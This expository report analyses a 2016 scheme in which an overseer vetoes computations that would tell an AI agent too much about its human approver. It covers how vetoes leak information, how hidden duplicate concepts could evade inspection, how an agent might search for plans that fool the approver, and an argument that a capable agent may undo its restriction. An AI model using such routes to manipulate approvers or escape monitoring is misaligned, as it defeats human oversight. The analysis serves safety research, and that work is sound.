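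The limit's effect also depends on which estimate it keeps vague. Benson-Tilsen considered an approver who answers either "Yes" or "No" with an explanation of what is wrong with the plan. Suppose, to put made-up numbers on his example, that P gives H an even chance of accepting and is almost sure that a rejection would be about the dosage. The entropy of H's whole answer is about 1 bit. A new result then raises the chance of acceptance to 80 per cent, but makes four different objections equally likely if H rejects the plan. The entropy of the whole answer rises to about 1.1 bits, while the entropy of the yes-or-no part falls from 1 bit to 0.72. A limit on the whole answer would treat this as a loss of information about H, even though A can now better predict whether H will accept, which is what it most needs to know.

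A limit on the yes-or-no part would have to hold for every possible plan, because A needs only one that H will accept. Benson-Tilsen expected these checks to take a lot of computation. There are more than 10¹⁴³ different 100-character texts using only 26 letters and a space, so P could not check H's answers one at a time. It would need estimates for whole classes of plans, and an average over a class can stay uncertain even as H's answer to one plan in it becomes clear.

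### When old results become informative

P needs more time to read K as K grows, and this extra time causes problems long before it is enough to compute H outright. With more time, P may find that a result it approved long ago is informative about H after all. Benson-Tilsen called this "sleeper information".

For example, suppose that A asks for a table showing how quickly certain drugs act. It would take 50,000 steps to work out how this table bears on H's decisions. P has 10,000 steps, finds no connection and approves the request. Later, when K is much larger, P has 100,000 steps. The table hasn't changed, but P can now use it, and its estimate of H sharpens. (The numbers are invented.)

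By that time, A has had the table for as long as P has. A also needs more time as K grows, but it may find the connection too. P can't undo its approval by deleting the entry, because A may already have drawn conclusions from it and other entries may depend on it. So P's estimate can break the limit without any new request for P to veto.

P could recheck all the old entries whenever a new one arrives. For a million entries, this takes about 500 billion checks, not counting combinations of entries. Even then, a check would only show that a result has already become informative, and A might be using it by then. If the designers instead fixed P's time allowance permanently, P would eventually be unable to read all of K and could no longer determine what K reveals.

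### What a veto gives away

When P vetoes a computation, K stays the same, but A still learns that the result would have been informative about H. If P approves, A learns that the result won't be informative. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that A therefore has, in effect, both K and an oracle that correctly answers the question "Is this informative about H?" It is then unclear what standard P must meet, because matching a simple program that reads K is no longer enough when A can also consult P.

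A yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit of information by Shannon's measure. If P vetoes one request in a hundred, each decision carries about 0.08 bits on average, so a thousand decisions carry at most about 81 bits. Much of this information would be about which computations bear on H and would be little help in predicting what H will answer.

In some versions of the scheme, however, a veto can reveal the output it withholds. In the earlier example, a computation X prints 1 or 0. A 1 would raise the probability that H accepts a plan from 0.5 to 0.95, and a 0 would barely change it. If P runs X in quarantine and vetoes any output that moves the estimate by more than 0.2, it will veto X only if the output is 1. If A can work this out, it can infer from the veto that X printed 1 and that H will accept the plan with a probability of 0.95.

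The same thing happens in query auditing, where a program called an auditor protects a database of private values by refusing any question whose answer would reveal too much when combined with earlier answers. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database contains three private numbers, and the auditor must not let anyone learn any of them exactly. A user asks for their sum and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses. The answer would give a number away only if all three were 5. If the largest were 7, for example, the user could not tell which of the three it was or what the other two were, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. The user can therefore work out from the refusal that all three are 5.

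In the other example, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn one of them to within 1. The user asks for the sum of the first two, and the auditor refuses, which reveals that both are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third, and gets 50. This is too small for the second number to be 99 or more, so the first two are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50. Shmatikov compares these refusals with those of witnesses who decline to testify on their lawyers' advice.

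Earlier work on auditing had overlooked the leak. According to the thesis *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, an attacker could use some previously suggested auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data.

In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy they called simulatable auditing. The auditor must decide whether to answer using only what the user already has, which is the earlier questions, their answers and the new question. It may not look at the true answer to the new question. Anyone with the same information could reproduce the decision, so a refusal reveals nothing about the data. In the example with the sum of 15, such an auditor would consider every set of three numbers that adds up to 15. In one of these sets, all three numbers are 5, and naming the largest would reveal all of them. The auditor therefore refuses to name the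 largest number, whatever the numbers really are. The drawback is that it also refuses when the largest is 7 and the answer would do no harm.

This remedy partly carries over to the 2016 scheme, though none of these works makes the comparison. Kenthapadi and colleagues used a similar measure for partial disclosure, comparing the probability that a private value lies in some small interval before and after the answers. To copy their rule, P would have to decide from K and the description of X alone, without seeing X's output. In the example where X prints 1 or 0, P could judge by the worst case, a change of 0.45, and veto X whatever it prints, so A would learn nothing about the output from the veto. P could instead judge by the expected change, 0.09, and always approve. Vetoes would again leak nothing, but one time in ten A would receive the output that raises the estimate to 0.95. Both rules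 also require P to make sensible estimates from outputs that X does not produce.

Another part of the remedy doesn't carry over to the 2016 scheme. Simulatable auditing treats a decision as harmless if the user could have worked it out. That is reasonable when the secret is a set of stored numbers that no amount of computation can recover from the permitted answers. In the 2016 scheme, A could work out the secret given enough computation. P's verdict on X is the result of a computation that A has not run. Under the definition of logical information, that result can be informative even when it follows entirely from what A already has. For a veto to give A no information, A would have to be able to reproduce P's reasoning with little computation. P would then have to predict at least as well as A, even though A could run P many times.

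One could also accept that refusals leak information and count what they reveal. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes an auditor that removes the danger from refusals for mixtures of questions about sums, largest and smallest values, and deviations. In the scheme, the equivalent would be to enter each verdict in K and count its effect on P's estimate of H. P would have to estimate what a verdict would reveal before giving it. If both a veto and an approval would reveal too much, P has no permissible answer, and A would learn even from silence that it had reached such a case.

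Approvals also leak information because K is a selection. Someone who sees three successful trials chosen from thirty should draw a different conclusion than if those three were the only trials. TsviBT raised this point about another use of logical information. Adding a fact to K assumes that the predictor will learn from the fact but not from being shown it, and he thought a good predictor probably shouldn't ignore being shown it.

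### Forbidden subjects in other forms

P inspects the computations that A requests, but has no such control over A's own thinking. The toy model keeps that thinking small by making A simple. If A were a large learned system, its designers would have to discourage or remove its internal thoughts about H. In a 2022 post on conceptual Doppelgängers, TsviBT argued that discouraging or removing thoughts about a subject would by default lead a mind to represent that subject in another form.

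A capable agent can get around the limit without any wish to deceive. It keeps looking for ways to understand the world, which includes the forbidden subject. When one way of understanding that subject becomes difficult or unavailable, the agent turns to the closest alternative.

Several of his examples involve no prohibition, and show how easily a mind can have two separate understandings of one thing. People had concepts of the morning star and the evening star before anyone realised that they were the same object. He also imagines a patient with a brain injury who talks as though blind, and describes coffee cups only in general terms, but reaches straight for the handle of the one on the table. Someone who listened to the patient would conclude that the patient had no visual knowledge of the cup, but the patient is evidently using some to reach for it. A person may be able to picture how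 to undo a stretch or a rotation, and have written a program that does the equivalent calculation with matrices. The same person may not notice when the program gives an answer that the picture would show to be wrong. An organisation can use one understanding of a subject at press conferences and another when it makes decisions.

An agent that has learned not to think about its approver, H, might still know a great deal about what makes a medical report convincing, and might never connect this knowledge with a reader. In that case, a search of its thoughts for H would find nothing, but the knowledge would still help to predict what H accepts.

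TsviBT gives an example of an obvious duplicate concept, in which a mind puts on a show of harmless thoughts that use the ordinary concept while its real planning uses a hidden copy. Knowing what one concept does would help predict what the other does, so a test for mutual logical information might find the pair.

Besides partial and scattered duplicates, TsviBT's list includes knowledge that is implicit or that lies outside the mind. Some might be built so deeply into how the mind works that it would look alien to a person thinking in ordinary terms. Some might serve only a few special purposes, or be used only in situations where the original concept never is. The test could miss partial knowledge that concerns only a few plans, because it would hardly change an estimate that covers all of them. It could also miss knowledge in an unfamiliar form, as in the chair example, because P might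 ignore what would take too long to recognise. This undermines the hope that a disguise which defeats P must also defeat A, because A built the concept and can use it at once, while P has to decipher it.

The 2022 post contains no experiments. Its examples show that duplicate concepts are possible, but not that a given form of training produces them. Its claim about what would happen by default is most convincing for a mind that is under strong pressure to understand the world and has many ways of doing so, which is also the kind of mind people would most want to apply the limit to.

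TsviBT also describes the opposite difficulty, the X-and-only-X problem. A mind may use many elements to understand one thing, but a single element may also help it understand many things. Knowing how to present evidence clearly, for instance, helps an agent both to persuade its approver and to write an honest report. Designers who try to remove everything an agent knows about its approver will therefore miss some of that knowledge and also destroy knowledge the agent needs for its work.

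## Why does the same limit stop the agent from doing useful work?

No step in Benson-Tilsen's safety argument depends on the plan being bad. Suppose A has found a real cure that H will recognise as a cure. A can then predict that H will accept it. P can predict this too, and its estimate is then as definite as the ones the limit was meant to prevent. If the argument shows that A can't find a plan that fools H, it also shows that A can't find a good plan that H will accept.

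Benson-Tilsen thought this looked like a fundamental problem with the approach. Looking for a good solution to someone's problem can be seen as looking for outputs that the person would approve, and finding one gives the agent logical information about that person. His example is molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials molecule by molecule. An agent asked for reliable designs would learn a lot about which designs a person expecting a good one will accept, even if it searched honestly and didn't try to manipulate the approver.

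The limit restricts A only on the subject that H asked about. If H judges cancer treatments and rejects everything else, an excellent bridge design reveals nothing about H's answers, because P already knew that H would reject it. A could therefore design bridges freely.

### Counting the bits

An example with invented numbers shows how closely the useful and manipulative cases match. A can output any of 2²⁰ plans. H would accept 256 of them, made up of all 64 good plans and 192 that merely fool H. P has these totals but can't distinguish between the plans, so it gives each one a 256 in 2²⁰ chance of acceptance, which is 1 in 4,096, or 2⁻¹².

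Now A runs a search and finds that plan 731 is good. Since H accepts all good plans, P's probability that H accepts plan 731 rises from 2⁻¹² to 1. Measured by KL divergence, this is a gain of log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits. The gain would also have been 12 bits if A had instead simulated H and found that plan 731 was worthless but that H would accept it, because P's probability would again have risen from 2⁻¹² to 1.

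Another measure from Benson-Tilsen's list would not separate the cure from the fraud. All the measures on the list depend only on P's estimates of H before and after, and in one case on H's true answer, and these are the same for both results. The total variation is 0.9998 for both. The entropy of this one answer falls by only 0.003 bits, because P was already almost sure that H would reject the plan. The joint entropy of H's answers to all the plans falls by 12 bits. A limit on the first fall would let both results through, and a limit on the second would stop both.

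The results do differ in what they reveal about G. Before the search, the chance that plan 731 was good was 64 in 1,048,576, or 2⁻¹⁴. Learning that it is good gives 14 bits about G, and learning that it is a fraud gives less than a thousandth of a bit. But the 2016 rule measures only information about H. (A rule that exempts information about the goal is a different proposal, with its own difficulties.)

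The 12 bits come from H's competence. If H accepted good plans no more often than other plans, the agent could learn nothing about H's answer from knowing that a plan was good, but H would be useless as a safeguard. The next table varies how often H accepts a good plan while keeping the total number of accepted plans at 256.

| Chance that H accepts a good plan | Information about H's answer from learning that the plan is good |
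|---|---|
| 1 in 4,096 | 0 bits |
| 13% | 1.0 bit |
| 50% | 5.0 bits |
| 90% | 10.3 bits |
| 100% | 12 bits |

So the better the approver, the more any good plan reveals about them. The table shows that with a limit of 1 bit per answer, the best plan A can knowingly find has about a 13 per cent chance of acceptance, whether it is a cure or a fraud. A limit of 5 bits raises that chance to 50 per cent for both.

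A could also test plans one at a time by running G on each. On average, it would take about 16,000 tests to reach the first good plan. Almost every result would be "not good", which hardly changes P's estimate, because P expected H to reject the plan anyway. What happens next depends on how P judges a computation:

- If P looks at the actual output, it approves thousands of failures and vetoes the first success. A can then infer from the veto that this plan is the good one, the kind of leak that query auditors have.
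- If P considers the worst case, it vetoes every test, because any of them might come out "good".
- If P considers the expected change, each test gives well under a hundredth of a bit, so P approves them all, including the one that succeeds.

Each version applies the same treatment to a simulation that tests whether plans fool H. Three times as many plans fool H as are good, so that search would find its first deceptive plan sooner, after about 5,400 tests.

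It still matters which search A runs, because if A looks for plans that H will accept, three out of four plans it finds will be frauds. In *User maximization*, a wiki entry from March 2016, Yudkowsky warns against this kind of search, because an AI system that maximises a formula containing a user interaction has in effect been told to optimise the user. For example, a system that maximises the probability of carrying out the user's instructions could try to get the user to give easier ones. The instructions should be a constant outside the formula. In the toy model, G is meant to be such a constant, and an honest A consults G and never H. This avoids the mistake Yudkowsky describes, but P vetoes the honest search anyway, because its result changes P's estimate of H just as much.

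### A bound on useful information

The example is a case of a general rule about Shannon information. Treat G, H and the result X as random variables, and write I(G; X) for the information that X gives about G. There are two ways to count the information that X gives about G and H together. One can start with H and add whatever X reveals about G to someone who already knows H, or start with G and add whatever X reveals about H to someone who already knows G:

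I(G, H; X) = I(H; X) + I(G; X | H)

I(G, H; X) = I(G; X) + I(H; X | G)

The right-hand sides must be equal, so

I(G; X) = I(H; X) + I(G; X | H) − I(H; X | G).

The last term is never negative, so leaving it out can only make the right-hand side larger. Also, X can't remove more uncertainty about G than there is. For someone who knows H, that uncertainty is written H(G | H), where the first H is the usual symbol for entropy and the second is the approver. This gives the bound:

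I(G; X) ≤ I(H; X) + H(G | H).

The limit caps how much information the agent can have about the approver. The agent's useful information can exceed its information about the approver by at most the uncertainty about the goal that would remain for someone who knew all the approver's answers.

Suppose X names one of the 64 good plans, chosen at random. X then gives 14 bits about G. Twelve of these bits place the plan among the 256 that H accepts, and the other 2 place it among the quarter of those 256 that are good. If the limit is below 12 bits, P can't let A have this result.

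Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund proved the same inequality for a data privacy problem in *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage* (2022). Someone holds useful data that are correlated with private data, and wants to publish something that reveals as much as possible about the useful data while leaking at most a fixed number of bits about the private data. They show that the publication can reveal more bits about the useful data than it is allowed to leak about the private data only if someone who knew the private data would still be uncertain about the useful data. They don't discuss the 2016 scheme, but their result applies to it if H's answers are treated as the private data, G as the useful data and the result of X as what is published.

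They also show that if the useful data have more entropy than the private data, a publisher can construct something to release that reveals more about the useful data than the permitted leak. But the construction uses both sets of data, so in the scheme, whoever built it would already have to know how H answers.

If H's answers fully determine the goal, H(G | H) is zero and the agent's useful information can't exceed the limit. This would be true of a perfect approver, who accepts every good plan and no others. No plan could fool that approver, so the limit would take away the agent's usefulness without protecting against anything.

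A fallible approver's answers might also determine the goal. An approver, H, who is fooled by a fraudulent document might reject it when a critic's note is attached. If H's answers to all such combinations of document and note would expose every fraud, the complete list of answers determines which plans are good, even though H is often wrong about a document shown alone.

In the example with 2²⁰ plans, H's answers don't fully determine the goal. Someone who knew which 256 plans H accepts would still have to find out which 64 of them are good. That leaves about 204 bits of uncertainty, compared with about 984 bits for someone who knew only the totals. The bound alone would therefore permit up to 204 bits of information about the goal without any information about H. But this information only answers questions such as whether the third accepted plan is good, which doesn't help an agent that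 has no idea which plan is third. To name a good plan, the agent still needs 12 bits of information about H.

### Why the bound is only a guide

The derivation works only if counting information in either order gives the same total. This is true of Shannon information, but often false for reasoners with limited time.

*Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a closely related principle called symmetry of information. It concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. If programs have no time limit, any two strings contain roughly the same amount of information about each other. The classical proof relies on exhaustive search, so it doesn't carry over to programs with a time limit. Ronneburger proved in 2004 that the symmetry fails for Leonid Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm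 of a program's running time to its length. There is strong evidence that it also fails for programs that must finish in polynomial time, but a proof would settle long-standing open problems.

People usually expect failure because some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Order can also matter in ordinary data. Finzi and colleagues point out that language models learn English text better from left to right than in reverse, though the text contains the same information either way by Shannon's measure.

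Cryptographers have had similar trouble with the "leakage chain rule", which limits how much a leak can reduce a secret's entropy for an observer with limited computing power. *Modulus Computational Entropy* (2013) looks for the weakest condition under which this rule holds for the standard definition of computational entropy, and finds that it holds in cases including when the leak is relatively short. So a version of the bound for limited reasoners might hold under extra conditions, but one can't assume that it does.

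The bound can fail outright for logical information, as in this arithmetic example, which none of these works uses. A published number is the product of two different large primes, and the agent must find them. H multiplies the two numbers in a plan and accepts it if both are greater than 1 and their product is the published number. Only one pair passes, so H's answers determine the goal, and under the bound A can't learn more about the goal than about H.

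But P can multiply, so it can already work out what H would answer for any pair, and no result can change its estimate of H. P can't find the factors itself, and might assign a probability of one half to the fifth digit of the smaller prime being odd. When the search finds the primes, it settles that digit and all the others. The search therefore gives P a lot of logical information about G but none about H.

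A natural fix is to replace H(G | H) with P's own uncertainty about G once it knows H's answers. In the factoring task that uncertainty is large, because P can't work backwards from H's rule to the primes. But then no theorem guarantees the inequality, because P's estimates may be inconsistent with one another. In the XOR example from TsviBT, P gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 to two claims that are equivalent given what it knows. The bound is still a reasonable warning when P can't easily tell what H will say about a plan, but it doesn't prove that a particular computation must break the limit.

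### Tools and objects that reveal people

Benson-Tilsen also described a more diffuse conflict. A computation can be informative about H without describing any person, as in the earlier dosage example. This is especially likely for tools that help with almost any task, since predicting people is one of those tasks.

His example is an algorithm for inverting matrices. A matrix is a table of numbers, and inverting one is a standard way to solve many equations at once. This is useful both for simulating how a drug spreads through the body and for fitting a statistical model of people's opinions. Suppose P could predict H better by fitting such a model, but the fit takes a billion steps and P has only 200 million. A new algorithm that needs only 100 million steps would let P fit the model. The algorithm contains no facts about people, but adding it to K improves P's estimate of H, so by definition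 it is informative about H and P may have to veto it.

A could break the limit even while trying to respect it. For example, A might sensibly search for computations that are informative about G but not about H. Benson-Tilsen thought that P might veto this search too, because knowing that a computation is uninformative about H is itself a little information about H. At the least, it saves P the time it would have spent running that computation.

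Modelling anything that people made or think about also means modelling people to some extent. An agent can infer roughly how tall a kitchen's users are from the height of the worktop, and something about what reviewers find convincing from a list of the medical trials that received funding. An agent working on a cancer cure has to model the human body, and much of what it learns also applies to the approver. For example, a simulation of how a drug affects patients' concentration is a partial model of how anyone concentrates, including the approver.

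Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion*, an article in an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, describes the problem of building a very good mathematician that never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, which shows that it is divisible by 9. The mathematician might have to ignore that method whenever it saw the number, and it is unclear what would happen if someone asked it to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), which equals 333. The forbidden fact is a single yes or no, but ordinary arithmetic reveals it in many ways. A person's judgement is presumably connected to far more of what an agent might want to know.

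*Epistemic exclusion* also gives the example of an AI system that is good at predicting everything except the contents of your basement. According to the article, many naive designs would lead the system to build a substitute for the forbidden model, because this would improve its predictions of everything else, which are the useful part of its work.

A later essay, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, argues that an AI system that needs the forbidden knowledge to do its job may find it necessary to undo the exclusion, so the restriction will last only until such a need arises. The essay supports this with one scenario, which it acknowledges is limited evidence. If the essay is right, lost usefulness is also a safety problem, because it gives a capable agent a legitimate reason to remove the limit.

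This wider entanglement is still a weaker objection than the one about searching for good plans, because the scheme limits information about H rather than banning it. The height of a worktop probably gives P only a tiny fraction of a bit, but that would still count towards the running total that a safe version of the scheme needs. Suppose this total may not exceed 5 bits, and each useful result reveals 0.01 bits. A can then have 500 results, after which P must veto everything that reveals any more, however valuable. Benson-Tilsen expected A to be very restricted, but didn't estimate how much a typical scientific computation reveals about a person, so it is unclear how severe this problem is.

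### Does the argument rule out all useful work?

P learns something about H from a search result only if it couldn't already predict H's answer from the plan itself. It can predict the answer in the factoring task because it knows the rule that H applies, but it couldn't in the example with 2²⁰ plans because it couldn't tell the plans apart. The factoring task is therefore a counterexample to Benson-Tilsen's claim that computations useful to people are necessarily informative about people, at least if the information has to be about the approver's answers.

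Suppose that H checks factors by multiplying them, but might also accept a sufficiently flattering letter claiming that the job is impossible. P can predict what H will do with any pair of numbers, but not which letters H would accept. It would therefore approve a search for the factors and veto a search for a letter that H would accept. Benson-Tilsen hoped for this separation, in which the useful problem is hard to compute and uninformative about H. It depends on a check that P can carry out, which is also why mathematically specified problems are attractive in proposals such as *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi*.

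The argument is strongest when the approver alone defines what is valuable. If the task is to write a poem that H will enjoy, G is a question about H. The limit then forbids the knowledge the agent needs, and no better predictor or measure could change that. A limit loose enough to permit a good poem would also let the agent learn a lot about how to please H.

A cancer cure lies between these cases. Whether a drug shrinks tumours doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it, so G is a question about the world. The answer gives information about H only because H is competent enough to recognise a treatment that works. P can't check the plan quickly, because nobody can tell from a document whether the treatment will succeed. The 2016 rule therefore counts finding the cure as learning about H, even though A might know nothing about how to mislead H. This is a strong objection to that rule, but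 it doesn't show that every rule would treat the cure and the fraud alike.

The argument also doesn't rule out all the work that leads up to a cure. The simulation of a molecule binding to a tumour protein barely changed P's estimate of H, and A could probably collect many such results before their total effect reached the limit. The conflict becomes serious when K is close to identifying a treatment that works, because P can then begin to predict which plan H will accept. In the toy model, A delivers only a plan, so if A has to stop at that point, it delivers nothing.

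## Can a looser or narrower limit keep some safety and some usefulness?

Designers who still want a finished plan from A could change the limit in several ways. The limit could cover fewer of H's answers, measure information differently, apply to each request or to all of them together, or ignore information that follows from the goal. Benson-Tilsen considered covering fewer answers and listed options for measuring information. His post does not propose ignoring information that follows from the goal.

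### Limiting only some of the answers

The original limit covers H's response to every possible plan. Designers could instead exempt a class of plans, such as cancer treatments, and let A learn anything it can about how H judges them. A could then finish its search and deliver a plan. Benson-Tilsen objected that this gives up the safety, because A can search the exempt plans for manipulative ones.

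In the earlier example with 2²⁰ plans, H accepts 64 good plans and 192 frauds. If the designers exempt a random quarter of all plans from the limit, that quarter contains about 16 of the good plans and 48 of the frauds. Three out of four plans H would accept there are still frauds, and A may now find out which ones they are. The limit on the other plans doesn't help, because A can submit an exempt one.

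An exemption does better if H judges the exempt plans unusually well. For example, H might rarely make mistakes about short plans that end in a cheap laboratory test, and this class might contain ten good plans and one fraud. An agent looking for any plan H will accept would then deliver a good one ten times out of eleven, though an agent looking for the fraud could still find it. The improvement comes entirely from choosing a class that H judges well, and the designers could also get it by automatically rejecting every plan outside that class. H would never see the other plans, so there would be no reason to limit what A knows about H's answers to them.

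The exemption is also hard to confine to one field, because H probably reads plans for heart drugs and cancer drugs in much the same way. If A learns that H trusts a familiar trial design in one field, P's estimate for the other field changes too. P would then have to veto some of what the exemption was meant to allow.

### Average limits and worst-case limits

A limit of the same size can be strict or very loose, depending on the measure used. In a smaller example, H will accept exactly one of 1,024 equally likely plans, so the uncertainty about which one is 10 bits. The designers allow A to gain 3 bits.

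If they measure Shannon entropy, 7 bits of uncertainty must remain. An estimate that gives one plan a probability of almost 40 per cent and spreads the rest evenly over the other 1,023 meets this condition. With that estimate, A would have about a 40 per cent chance of naming the accepted plan, roughly 400 times its chance at the start.

Min-entropy depends only on the most likely outcome. If that outcome has probability p, the min-entropy is log₂(1/p). It also starts at 10 bits here, so after a fall of 3 bits no plan can have a probability above 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128. A 3-bit limit therefore allows one plan a probability of 40 per cent under Shannon entropy, but less than 1 per cent under min-entropy. Shannon entropy allows more because it is an average, so the remaining doubt about 1,023 unlikely plans can offset a high probability for one plan, and A has to name only one.

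Statisticians face a similar problem when they test model after model on the same held-back data. They can end up with a model that fits those data but fails on new cases, much as a plan can suit H but fail the patients. (The comparison with approvers is this report's own.) *Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) studies learning algorithms whose output reveals at most d bits about the data, on average. One of its proofs uses the fact that if the KL divergence between two distributions is small, no event is much more likely under the first than under the second.

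"Much more likely" leaves a lot of room. If an event has probability α for an agent with no information, d bits of information can raise its probability to at most

(d + 1) / log₂(1/α).

This follows from the definition of KL divergence. With d = 3 and α = 1/1,024, the bound is 4/10, in line with the example. For an event that started at one in a million, it is still 20 per cent. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) describes a similar result, in which an event with very low probability on fresh data has only "somewhat low" probability once the analysis depends on the data. Bassily and colleagues also show that the weakness is real, not just the result of a loose proof, by constructing a case in which a learner reveals only a fixed number of bits, yet with m examples has at least a 1/m chance of being wrong on half of all new cases. In more familiar settings, the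 chance of failure shrinks exponentially as m grows.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses a stricter measure, max-information. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any result can raise the probability of any possible data set. With a cap of 3 bits, nothing can become more than eight times as likely. If the same cap applied to an agent's information about H, an approver who wrongly accepts one worthless plan in a thousand would accept at most eight in a thousand from that agent. This is much closer to what a safety argument needs, but it relies on H being good to begin with, because a plan that already has a one-in-eight chance of being accepted can become certain to be accepted under the same cap.

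The measures also give different results for Benson-Tilsen's approver who answers "Yes", or "No" with an explanation. In the earlier version of that case, the chance of a yes rose from 50 to 80 per cent, but the Shannon entropy of the whole answer increased because the possible objections became more varied. Min-entropy falls by 0.68 bits there, so P would notice the gain. But min-entropy can also miss a gain. Suppose P sees a 90 per cent chance that H will object to the dosage and a 10 per cent chance of a yes, and a new result makes the two equally likely. Min-entropy rises from 0.15 bits to 1 bit because the most likely answer has become less likely, even though a yes is now five times as likely. A cap on the factor by which a result can raise the chance of a yes would detect both gains, so it looks like the best candidate for the scheme.

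Measuring the limit by the worst case doesn't make it any less restrictive for honest work. With 2²⁰ plans, any given plan starts with a 1 in 4,096 chance of acceptance. Three bits of Shannon information let A name a plan with about a one-in-three chance of acceptance, while a worst-case cap of 3 bits limits that chance to 1 in 512. These chances are the same whether the plan is a cure or a fraud. The stricter measure does give the designers a clear idea of what a given number of bits permits.

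### Limits on each step

A limit on each request lets A keep working as long as each step reveals little, but small gains add up, as the earlier example of thirty results showed. In the example with 2²⁰ plans, A needs 12 bits to identify a plan that H accepts, and 1,200 steps of 0.01 bit each provide them.

Shannon information adds up exactly across steps if each step counts only what is new, given the earlier results. Dwork and colleagues prove that their worst-case measure also gives a guarantee for a whole sequence of steps, even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. They also use a counting argument to show why the total matters. If k bits are enough to write down all the results so far, the next step can start from at most 2ᵏ different situations. If the chance of failure is β in each situation, the overall chance is at most 2ᵏβ. With β at one in a million, the chance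 of failure is at most about one in a thousand after ten bits of history, but after twenty bits the bound is above 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

Under a limit on the total, A eventually uses up its allowance for H. The designers could then bring in a new approver, much as statisticians in this position can collect fresh data. The new approver wouldn't share H's personal quirks, such as a soft spot for a particular laboratory, but would probably have read the same textbooks and have many of the same ordinary weaknesses. Most of what A knew about persuading H would therefore still be useful, so the designers could safely reset only the part of the allowance that A had used on H's quirks.

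### Exempting what follows from the goal

Each of these changes still limits only information about H, so none of them distinguishes a good plan from a fraud. A different rule would limit I(H; X | G), the information X gives about H to someone who already knows the goal G. This quantity also appears in the earlier bound on useful information.

With 2²⁰ plans, someone who knows G knows which 64 plans are good and that H accepts all of them. This person learns nothing new about H from the result "plan 731 is good", so P approves the search. H also accepts 192 of the 1,048,512 worthless plans, or 1 in 5,461. Learning that H would accept a particular worthless plan therefore gives 12.4 bits, so P vetoes a simulation that finds such a fraud. The original limit failed to separate these two cases. The separation would still work if H accepted only 90 per cent of the good plans, because learning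 that H would accept a particular one would give just 0.15 bits.

Cryptographers make a similar exception in secure function evaluation, where several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data. Dwork (2006) notes in a footnote to *Differential Privacy* that this protects privacy only "modulo the function to be computed", meaning that it does not hide a secret the result itself gives away. Here G would take the place of that function, and A would be allowed to learn anything about H that follows from G.

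Thresholdout, a statistical algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, applies something close to this rule, although it wasn't designed for approvers. It controls what an analyst learns from a set of held-back data. If a model does about as well on the held-back data as on the analyst's own data, the analyst receives only a confirmation; otherwise, the analyst receives a figure with random noise added. This lets the analyst learn as much as possible about the population but very little about the peculiarities of the sample. For a sample of size n, Thresholdout can answer exponentially many questions in n, provided that the analyst's models overfit no more than about n² times.

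Thresholdout works without anyone specifying the truth about the population, because a random sample differs from its population only by chance, and the mathematics of chance is well understood. H's mistakes are not random in this way. If H trusts a confident tone, other people probably do too, and there is no general theory of how far human judgement departs from the truth about cancer drugs, so in H's case somebody has to supply G.

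How much H then adds depends on how good G is. The next table uses made-up numbers and assumes that A picks at random from the plans that pass G. The last column shows how much A would learn about H from discovering that H accepts a particular passing plan, beyond what A could already infer from G's verdict.

| Plans that pass G | Good before H decides | Good among those H accepts | Information about H beyond G |
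|---|---|---|---|
| The 64 good plans only | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |
| 64 good and 64 bad, of which 16 fool H | 50% | 80% | 0.7 bits |
| 64 good and 960 bad, of which 192 fool H | 6% | 25% | 2 bits |
| All 1,048,576 plans | 0.006% | 25% | 12 bits |

In the first row G is perfect, so the limit protects an approver, H, who isn't needed. In the last row G is worthless, and the new rule is the same as the old limit. The second row is the most promising. H catches 48 of the 64 bad plans that G missed, so H is worth keeping. An honest agent that knows nothing about H beyond G would still win approval 62.5 per cent of the time, so it loses fairly little under a strict limit. But an agent that could predict H might always pick one of the 16 bad plans that H also misses.

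Among plans that pass an imperfect G, the rule separates good plans from frauds no better than the original limit did, because both kinds get the same verdict from G and reveal the same amount about H. The second row also assumes that G and H make different mistakes. The easiest way to get a G would be to train a program on plans that people have approved, but such a program might learn to pass whatever fools H. The exemption would then cover the frauds as well. A useful G has to be based on something other than approval, such as measurements of whether treatments work.

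P would have trouble applying the rule even with a sound G, because G is hard to compute and P doesn't know its verdict on most plans. P would have to estimate how surprised someone who knew all of G's verdicts would be. A rough substitute would be to let A add any verdict of G to K without counting it against the limit, and measure every other result against the enlarged list.

### What researchers found in data privacy

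The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977 that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this standard. In her example, people regard exact height as sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out Gross's height, whether or not Gross is in it.

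The general proof takes useful answers that the user couldn't have predicted, extracts a random-looking string from them, and uses that string as a key to scramble a secret about somebody. The scrambled secret is worthless by itself, but anyone who gets the useful answers can unscramble it. A database can avoid this by always returning an empty answer, but then it is useless, like Benson-Tilsen's rock. The abstract of a later paper by Dwork and Naor, *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, therefore includes the condition that the database is useful.

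Dwork contrasts this with encryption, which does achieve a standard of this kind. An encrypted message has a recipient with a key and an eavesdropper without one. With a database, the user who should learn something and the adversary who shouldn't are the same person. In the 2016 scheme, A is likewise both the researcher who should find a cure and the possible manipulator.

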